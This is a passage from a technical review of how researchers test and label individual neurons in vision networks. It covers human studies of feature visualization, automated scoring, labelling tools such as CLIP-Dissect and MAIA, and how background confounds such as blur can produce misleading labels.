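Both experiments used InceptionV1. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) again used whole photographs and compared nine networks, with 767 neurons and more than 1,900 participants. The networks had 6.8 to 89 million weights, and their training sets had about 1 million to 400 million images. One reason to expect larger networks to be easier to interpret was that they have more neurons and might not need to mix unrelated features in one neuron.

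With photographs as examples, participants were right about 80% of the time for every network, and no network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, the oldest of the nine. Synthetic images helped less than photographs wherever the researchers tested both. They did not test synthetic images for vision transformers, because there was no generally accepted way to make them. Synthetic images helped much more for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary one, as one would expect if such a network is less prone to the noise patterns, but they were still much less helpful than photographs.

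For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues made the task slightly harder by having people choose between photographs from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the most extreme ones in the dataset. The stronger photograph still activated the neuron more than 99% of images did. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as examples and fell almost to chance with synthetic images. What people had learned from the synthetic images hardly applied to less extreme activations.

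Experiments like these are expensive. Testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 neurons would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program that estimates how alike two images look to people. Let q₊ and q₋ be the two test images, with high and low activation, and let E₊ and E₋ be the two sets of examples. The average similarity between a test image and a set is s, and

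margin = [s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₊, E₋)] − [s(q₋, E₊) − s(q₋, E₋)]

The margin is large if each test image resembles its own set more than the other one. A standard function turns the margin into a probability of answering correctly, and the neuron's score is the average of this probability over 20 trials. Across neurons, the score's correlation with people's accuracy was 0.80, close to 0.82, the highest correlation possible given the noise in the human data. The score also correctly predicted which untested neurons people would find easy or hard.

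The group then scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks, using photographs as examples. Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. InceptionV1 had the highest average, and networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores.

A neuron can score well and still be mislabelled. A blur neuron, for example, would score well if the photographs that activated it most all showed bees. When Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, its average score peaked at about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then declined as accuracy rose. They suspect that the network first learns simple cues, such as the colour blue, which makes a fish slightly more likely. If they are right, some of the neurons that are easiest to interpret may respond to an object's surroundings. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025)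 adds related measures, including one for whether a neuron's example images show several distinct themes and one for whether they share a clear theme, which can itself be a confound.

### Different paths through the network

Testing the premise that a neuron responds to the same thing in photographs as in its optimized image does not require asking people. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) examined the output neurons of InceptionV1, whose classes are known. If an optimized image for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in the layers before the output as photographs of cats do.

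For each layer, the researchers measured how similarly two images activate its neurons. They compared photographs of the same class, photographs of different classes, and photographs with the optimized image for their class:

score = (optimized − different) / (same − different)

"Optimized", "different" and "same" stand for the average similarity in each comparison. The score is 1 if the optimized image is as similar to photographs of its class as those photographs are to each other, and 0 if it is only as similar to them as photographs of a different class are.

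The score was close to zero through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In those earlier layers, an optimized image of a cat has about as much in common with a photo of a cat as a photo of a pizza does. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images.

The test is somewhat unfair to a method meant to leave out confounds. Photographs of airplanes are similar partly because many of them show sky. If the optimized image leaves out the sky because the airplane neuron doesn't respond to it, the score goes down even though the method has worked. But this can hardly explain a score near zero in layers where many neurons are thought to respond to parts of objects, because a good image of a cat should still activate neurons for ears and paws. The finding also covers only output neurons and one method of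 making the images. For a neuron in an early layer, such as a curve detector, the paths have fewer steps in which they could diverge.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it to make its visualizations misleading while barely changing its behaviour on photographs.

### What a maximum leaves open

An optimized image is an attempt to find the input with the highest possible activation. Geirhos and colleagues asked what one could infer about other inputs from the maximum and the minimum, even if the program found both exactly. Two invented neurons show the difficulty. Let w again be the amount of wildlife and b the amount of blur, both between 0 and 1, and suppose that

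neuron A = 0.9w + 0.1b

neuron B = 0.1w + 0.9b

Both neurons have their highest activation, 1, at w = b = 1, so their optimized images would be the same, an animal in front of a blurred background. But for an animal in front of a sharp background, neuron A has an activation of 0.9 and neuron B has an activation of 0.1. Everything in the optimized image contributes to each neuron's activation, as the argument from causes requires, but the image doesn't show that A responds mainly to wildlife and B mainly to blur.

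Even if we know which images activate a neuron most and least, and the activation each produces, we can't guarantee better predictions for new images than always guessing the midpoint of those two activations. We can't even guarantee a correct answer to whether a new image's activation will be nearer the maximum or the minimum. This remains true when the network is trained on real data. Guarantees are possible only for functions we already know a lot about, such as a straight line in one variable, which two points determine completely.

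This is a statement about the worst case, so predictions from optimized images can still be mostly right. People in the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues were right 82% of the time. Photographs have the same limitation, since a neuron's strongest photographs don't determine its response to other images either. Still, the near-chance results at the 99th percentile suggest that the gap between extreme and ordinary activations matters in practice.

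### Using an optimized image to test a label

An optimized image is most useful when it lacks the feature the neuron was named for. Suppose researchers have named a neuron "small wildlife", but its optimized image contains only soft green patches and activates the neuron more strongly than any photograph. The neuron then doesn't need an animal to respond. The regularizer may have influenced which image the program found, but the measured activation is still evidence against the label. It doesn't prove that animals have no effect, because if the neuron responded to either animals or green patches, the program might have found the patches first and stopped there.

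An object that appears in the image is weaker evidence, because it may come from the prior or contribute only a little to the activation. Researchers can check by painting it out and measuring the activation again, or by repeating the optimization with a different regularizer. If fingers passed both checks for an output neuron such as "tench", that would suggest the network had learned to use them. For the carton neuron mislabelled "cat", an image of empty cartons would suggest that the wrong label came only from the probe images.

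Defenders of feature visualization can fairly say that they never proposed relying on the optimized image alone. *Feature Visualization* states that the method will never give a complete understanding by itself, and the work on curve detectors combined it with photographs, drawings and weights. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend it for exploring ideas, not for confirming them. A researcher who sees stripes in an optimized image can then test the neuron on plain baseballs and striped shirts, which a participant with a few seconds per trial can't do.

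On this view, researchers should judge the method by how often it suggests a confound that photographs would have hidden, which neither prediction accuracy nor the occlusion task measures directly. The ResNet18 trained on pictures with class names written in the corner would allow a better test, because some of its neurons respond to the writing. Researchers could show one group of people the optimized images for those neurons and another group the photographs that activate them most, then count how many in each group answer "text" instead of "truck".

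## Automatic neuron labelling and how well the labels predict activations

The last group of layers in a ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons, too many for researchers to name by looking at pictures. Several programs now propose labels automatically, usually with a vision-language model replacing the people who outlined concepts or compared photographs. These programs are much faster than people, but each can still name a neuron after a confound.

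### How four labelling programs work

MILAN, whose descriptions picked out the text neurons in the ResNet18 trained on pictures with class names, starts from the 15 images that activate a neuron most and marks the active regions. Its developers collected descriptions that people had written for such sets of regions and trained a captioning network on them. For a new neuron, the program looks for the description d with the highest value of

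log p(d | regions) − λ log p(d)

The first term is high when d is a likely description of these regions. The second term lowers the score of phrases that are likely for any neuron, and λ sets how strongly. Suppose λ is 1 and "animals" has a probability of 0.2 for these regions and 0.1 for neurons in general. Its score is log 2. "Striped fur" has probabilities of 0.05 and 0.005, so it scores log 10 and is chosen over "animals", even though it is a less likely description of the regions.

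This correction removes vague phrases but not confounds. If all 15 images show a bee in front of a blurred background, "bee" and "blurred background" both fit, and a network trained on human descriptions will probably output the object's name.

CLIP-Dissect labels neurons without outlines or human descriptions. The vision-language model CLIP scores how well each candidate word fits each probe image. The program then picks the word whose scores best match the neuron's activations on the same images. In the usual version, the match depends on the 100 images with the highest activations.

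CLIP's own associations are a second source of confounds. CLIP learned from captioned images, and it may give an empty beehive a high score for "bee" because captions often mention bees and beehives together. A neuron that responds to the written word "truck" might also get the label "truck", because text in an image can mislead models like CLIP, as in the apple and iPod example.

Both programs produce a single description from the top of the activation range. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, use a weighted sum of concepts fitted to the whole range. An explanation with two concepts has the form

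predicted activation = w₁ × P(dog) + w₂ × P(pet)

where P(dog) is the probability that the image shows a dog. If w₁ is 2 and w₂ is 1, a clear picture of a dog has a predicted activation of 3 and a picture of a cat has 1. The probabilities come either from the dataset's own labels or from SigLIP, another vision-language model, which Oikarinen and Weng calibrated on ImageNet labels. A regression first finds a fairly small set of useful concepts. A search then adds them one at a time, trying the ten with the largest weights at each step, until the prediction stops improving or the explanation has ten concepts.

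Regression is useful when two properties are correlated, because it fits their weights jointly. The earlier example of a blur neuron had 1,000 images, 100 of which showed wildlife without blur or blur without wildlife. With both concepts on the list, the regression would give "blurred background" a weight of 1 and "wildlife" a weight of 0. Without "blurred background", the best prediction would be 0.1 + 0.8 × P(wildlife), and this good fit would make the blur neuron look like a wildlife neuron.

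The explanation therefore depends heavily on the list of concepts. In the SigLIP version, the list combines the dataset's class names, the concepts from Broden and 6,800 English nouns. Broden supplies some colours and textures, but few of the nouns describe how a photograph was taken. The search could also describe the blur neuron as a sum of bees, daisies and hummingbirds. Each added concept would improve the prediction and make the explanation look more detailed, but the explanation would still not mention blur.

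Unlike the other three, MAIA runs experiments. A language model that can also interpret images writes small programs that call a set of tools. It can look at the images that activate the neuron most, have an image generator make a picture from a written prompt, edit an existing picture, and measure the resulting activation. After several rounds of this, it writes a label.

MAIA could generate an image of a bee on a flower, sharpen the background and measure whether the activation falls. This is the right test for the blur neuron, and none of the other three programs can run it. But MAIA will run it only if its language model proposes blur as a possible explanation. If the image generator gives bees, daisies and ladybirds blurred backgrounds in close-up, and puts minivans in sharp streets, a round of prompts that name only objects will support the wrong label, "small wildlife".

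Generated pictures can also share smooth textures or lighting. A neuron that responds to crosswalks only in photographs might stay inactive for every generated crosswalk, as the crosswalk neuron did for several renderings. MAIA could then reject a label that works well on ordinary photographs.

### How much the strongest images matter

Oikarinen and Weng measured what a label based on the top images leaves out. They ablated the neurons of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 one at a time and recorded how much each ablation changed accuracy and loss on each of 50,000 validation images. The loss is higher when the network gives the right class less probability. For each neuron, they then ranked the images by activation and added up the sizes of the changes, whether harmful or helpful.

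| Images with the highest activations | Share of all images | Share of the neuron's total effect, all layers | Share in the last group of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

MILAN's 15 images each have nearly nine times the effect of an average image, but together they account for only about 0.25% of the total effect. CLIP-Dissect's 100 images account for 1.5%, and even the strongest 10% of all images account for less than a third.

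These figures may overstate how much there is to explain at low activations. The measure adds up absolute changes in the loss, so thousands of tiny changes can make up a large share of the total even if none of them changes an answer. The table shows that a neuron's influence is spread widely, but its weak activations may have no separate meaning.

Some weak activations do seem to follow a pattern. Neuron 136 in the last group of layers responds strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. Labels based on its top images mention only snow. Oikarinen and Weng consider snow and dogs two distinct roles, and a weighted sum can include both. The neuron might instead respond to something that ski slopes share with many dog pictures, such as pale, evenly lit surfaces. The weighted sum fits both readings, but pictures of black dogs on dark carpets would help to decide between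 them.

### Two checks on the measures themselves

People who rate a label usually see only the neuron's strongest images, as they did for the lamp neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues show that such ratings measure only precision, which they call recall.

Their sanity checks deliberately damage the concept labels to test whether a measure responds. One check deletes a random half of the correct labels, which the difference between class averages did not detect. Another adds wrong labels at random.

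A hypothetical neuron shows why many measures fail at least one of the checks. It is active on exactly the 100 images, out of 10,000, that show its concept. The first check removes 50 of the 100 labels. The second adds 100 labels to images where the neuron is inactive.

| Measure | Correct labels | Half the labels missing | 100 wrong labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
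| Accuracy | 1 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.997 | 0.75 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Wrong labels don't affect precision, which is computed only on active images, and missing labels don't affect recall, which is computed only on labelled images. Accuracy barely changes in either case because the 9,900 inactive images dominate it, and AUROC also barely changes when labels are missing. Only IoU and the correlation drop clearly in both cases.

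For the pet neuron in the earlier six-image example, the name "dog" is too narrow, which corresponds to missing labels, and "animal" is too broad, which corresponds to extra labels. Rating the top images can miss both mistakes. For example, "dog" may fit all 15 of the images that activate the neuron most strongly, even if the next thousand show cats and rabbits.

CoSy has a related problem. It tests a label by generating images from it and comparing the neuron's activations on them with its activations on unrelated control images. If the pet neuron is labelled "dog", all the generated dogs will activate it and few control images will, so the AUROC, one of CoSy's scores, will be close to 1 even though the neuron also responds to cats and rabbits.

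A wrong label can also pass this test because of a confound. Suppose the blur neuron is labelled "bee", and 95% of the generated bee images but only 10% of the control images have blurred backgrounds. If the neuron's activation is 1 for blur and 0 otherwise, the AUROC is 0.95 × 0.90 + ½ × (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90), or about 0.93. Using newly generated images doesn't remove the confound, because the generator has learned to reproduce the blurred backgrounds common in photographs of bees.

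### The crowdsourced comparison of 2026

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, compared labelling methods using the Pearson correlation over all inputs, one of the two measures that reacted to both kinds of damage. For a neuron with activations a and a label with concept values c, it is

correlation = average of (a − mean of a)(c − mean of c) / (spread of a × spread of c)

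where the spread is the standard deviation. The value is 1 if the activation rises and falls exactly with the concept and 0 if the two have no linear relationship.

Testing how well a label predicts a neuron's activations is difficult because someone has to judge whether each image shows the concept. Paying for this on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images costs about $600 for a single neuron and label. Random samples are cheaper, but they often contain no examples of a rare concept. If 50 of the 50,000 images show the concept, a random sample of 180 will miss all of them about five times out of six.

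The researchers therefore drew informative images more often, a technique called importance sampling. The ideal chance of drawing an image is proportional to

|normalized activation × normalized concept value|

because images with a large product contribute most to the correlation. Nobody knows the concept values before the study, so SigLIP estimates them. One draw in five ignores these estimates and picks from all images with equal chance, which gives images that SigLIP misjudges a chance to appear. The calculation then corrects for the uneven sampling. An image with 50 times its normal chance of being drawn counts only one fiftieth as much. This cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

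The raters' mistakes were a separate problem. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, they gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time. Errors at this rate can swamp a rare concept, since 23% of the many images without it will get a false "yes" from any one rater. The researchers combined the answers with Bayes' rule, starting from a prior probability that the concept is present. With a fixed prior of 5%, two "yes" answers out of three give

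0.05 × 0.77² × 0.23 / (0.05 × 0.77² × 0.23 + 0.95 × 0.23² × 0.77) ≈ 0.15

If two of the three answers are "yes", the calculated probability that the concept is present is only 15%, although a majority vote would have counted it as present. Three "yes" answers raise the probability to 66%. In the other version, SigLIP supplies a different prior for each image. If that prior is 50%, two "yes" answers out of three give a probability of 77%.

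Together, the two techniques reduced the cost of the main study from about $90,000 to $2,160. The study covered 100 neurons in the last group of layers of a ResNet-50 and 100 in a late layer of the vision transformer ViT-B/16, both trained on ImageNet. For each neuron, the researchers tested labels from five methods, and three raters judged 180 images per label.

The two of the five methods not yet described are INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect. INVERT searches a dataset's class labels for the one that the neuron's activations separate best, as measured by AUROC. Describe-and-Dissect uses pretrained models to caption the top images and turn the captions into a description. The human study left out MILAN and network dissection because both had scored poorly in an automatic comparison. Linear Explanations was limited to one concept per neuron to keep the comparison fair.

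| Method | Average correlation with SigLIP's prior | Average correlation with the fixed prior |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.213 | 0.114 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.146 | 0.098 |
| INVERT | 0.132 | 0.081 |
| MAIA | 0.113 | 0.072 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.104 | 0.085 |

Linear Explanations came first in both columns, which the researchers think is because it is the only method designed to explain the full range of activations. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect did not beat CLIP-Dissect, which is much simpler. The researchers attribute this to uneven quality and to overly specific descriptions, which result from focusing on the images that activate a neuron most strongly. MAIA sometimes returned only "Undetermined Selectivity", and it would need roughly 255 hours to label the 2,048 ResNet-50 neurons, compared with about five minutes for CLIP-Dissect.

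The size of Linear Explanations' lead is less certain than its rank. Its labels came from the version that uses SigLIP, which also supplied the prior in the first column. If SigLIP associates beehives with bees, this could lead the method to label a beehive neuron "bee" and also bias the ratings of beehive pictures towards "bee present". With the fixed prior, the lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant for either network. Using a newer version of SigLIP left the ranking almost unchanged, but the two versions may well share the same associations.

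The study used neurons near the output of two ImageNet networks, so the ranking might differ in other layers or networks. Network dissection might do better in earlier layers or on scene classifiers, which suit the concepts in Broden. The language-model methods might do better on sparse autoencoder features, if fewer of those features respond to unrelated things.

### What a correlation of 0.2 means

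A correlation of 0.2 means the label accounts for about 4% of the variation in the neuron's activation, since 0.2 squared is 0.04. Such a label is little help in predicting how strongly the neuron will activate on a new image.

Noisy ratings probably explain some of the shortfall. Agreement between raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.27 for the ResNet-50 labels and 0.19 for the transformer labels. Three of the researchers reached 0.77 when they rated images in a smaller test, although that test used clear ImageNet classes instead of the programs' labels.

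A neuron that responds to several concepts also limits how well any single label can predict its activations. Neuron 108 in the ResNet-50, for example, responds to both trains and invertebrates. When SigLIP was used to predict ResNet-50 neurons' activations from Linear Explanations, the average correlation with the real activations was 0.24 for explanations limited to one concept and 0.38 for those allowed more. But Oikarinen and Weng also replaced each neuron's activation with the predicted one and measured how far the network's loss moved from its normal value. On a scale where always using the neuron's average scores 0 and a perfect prediction scores 1, the longer explanations averaged 0.07.

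A reasonable label can have a low correlation with a neuron's activations when the concept is rare. Yan and colleagues used a simulated neuron whose concept appears in one image out of 1,000. The neuron's correlation with the concept is only 0.12 because nearly all its activity falls on other images.

More worryingly, a label can score well because of a confound in the dataset. The blur neuron in the 1,000-image example has a correlation of 0.62 with "wildlife", about three times the best average in the crowdsourced study. Even if raters labelled every image without mistakes, "wildlife" would score well because it does predict blur in that dataset.

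Some transformer neurons in the study had correlations above 0.5. One of them, neuron 2187, seems to respond only to alpine ibexes and mountain goats. This label may well be right, but photographs of these animals usually include bare rock or a steep slope, and the correlation can't show how much the surroundings contribute to the neuron's activation. Pictures of an ibex in a stable and of an empty rock face would test this.

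*Beyond Top Activations* includes one test on images from outside ImageNet. For each class in another dataset, the researchers found the ResNet-50 neuron whose label was closest to the class name and measured how well its activation picked out that class. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.79 for Linear Explanations, 0.76 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.75 for INVERT and 0.70 for Describe-and-Dissect. On Places365, Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect were nearly tied at 0.73. A label that relied on a habit specific to ImageNet photographers should do worse on this test, but the test would miss reliance on habits that all photographers share, such as blurring the background behind a bird.

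### Contrastive examples

A picture of a cat on a sofa would show that the carton neuron's label, "cat", is wrong. Bouanani and colleagues look for such pictures automatically. For each top image, they take the images in the probe dataset whose activation is below the neuron's average and choose the one most similar to the top image, as measured by a CLIP-type model.

They use the resulting pairs at two stages. First, a vision-language model sees a grid of top images and a grid of their counterparts and describes what appears only in the first grid. This produces candidate labels such as "carton". Then a method called Contrastive Semantic Projection chooses among the candidates. It represents each image as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and subtracts what the top image shares with its counterpart:

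v = p − γ (p · n) n

Here p is the embedding of the top image, n is the embedding of its counterpart, p · n measures how closely the two align in direction, and γ sets how much to subtract. The method sums the results for all pairs, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and chooses the label whose text embedding best matches this sum.

As a simplified example, suppose each image is represented by two numbers, the first for "carton" and the second for "cat". A cat in a carton has p = (0.6, 0.8) and a cat on a sofa has n = (0, 1), so p · n = 0.8.

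| γ | Carton | Cat | Chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | cat |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | carton |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | carton |

In real embeddings, "carton" and "cat" may overlap, in which case a large γ also removes part of the right concept. Bouanani and colleagues therefore treat γ as adjustable.

This procedure does use evidence about a confound, because it looks for images that have the suspected object but don't activate the neuron. In the blur example, the natural comparison would be between the wildlife close-ups and the ten wildlife pictures with sharp backgrounds, and it would suggest that the neuron responds to blur. Those ten pictures have very little influence on an average over 1,000 images.

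If the probe dataset lacked those ten pictures, the closest image with a low activation might be a sharply focused flowerbed without a bee. The comparison would then suggest that the bee matters, which would strengthen the wrong label. The method also never edits a picture, so the two images in a pair may differ in several ways at once.

Bouanani and colleagues report better labels for ImageNet networks and for features from sparse autoencoders. They evaluated the chosen labels with generated images, as CoSy does, and with the correlation between activations and SigLIP's scores on real photographs. Both scores can be high for a confounded label, as they were for the blur neuron. An improvement therefore shows that the labels predict activations better on average, but not how many confounded labels the method corrected. Testing the method on the text neurons that MILAN found would allow a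 direct count.

The skin-lesion test applies the method to dermatology photographs from ISIC 2019, using a CLIP-type model made for skin lesions. Nearly all the images show a lesion on skin, so a description of only the images that most activate a neuron can easily be too general to help. Bouanani and colleagues report that neurons often respond to subtle patterns associated with malignant lesions, and that these patterns became clear only when they compared similar lesions with high and low activations.

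More specific labels help a doctor who wants to know what the network responds to. But skin photographs can also contain rulers, ink marks and hair, and "irregular border" might be a plausible name for a neuron that responds partly to ink around a lesion. Contrastive pairs could expose this if the collection includes similar lesions without ink. Removing the ink from the same photograph and measuring the activation again would give stronger evidence, because the lesion would stay the same.

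### Proposing and checking labels in rounds

*LINE* avoids the limits of a fixed word list by having a language model propose concepts. An image generator draws them, and the neuron's activations on the drawings guide the next proposals. This loop could arrive at "soft green background" even if no list contained the phrase. But it searches for concepts that activate the neuron strongly, and "bee" will score well if the generator draws a blurred close-up. The search is then unlikely to try a coin on a blurred cloth, which would test whether the neuron responds to blur without a bee.

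Select, Hypothesize and Verify, another method from 2026, selects images that represent a neuron's behaviour, forms a hypothesis about the concept and then checks that the concept activates the neuron. This check would catch labels like "paper_towels, jar", the concept-induction label whose web pictures never activated neuron 60. It would miss the error in labelling the blur neuron "bee" if the bие pictures used for verification had blurred backgrounds.

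Both methods could test for a confound with a small change to their prompts. Besides "a bee", the program would prompt for a bee in front of a sharp brick wall and a coin on a blurred cloth, then check that the pictures match the prompts. The blur neuron would respond to the coin but not to the bee by the wall, so the label "bee" would fail the test.
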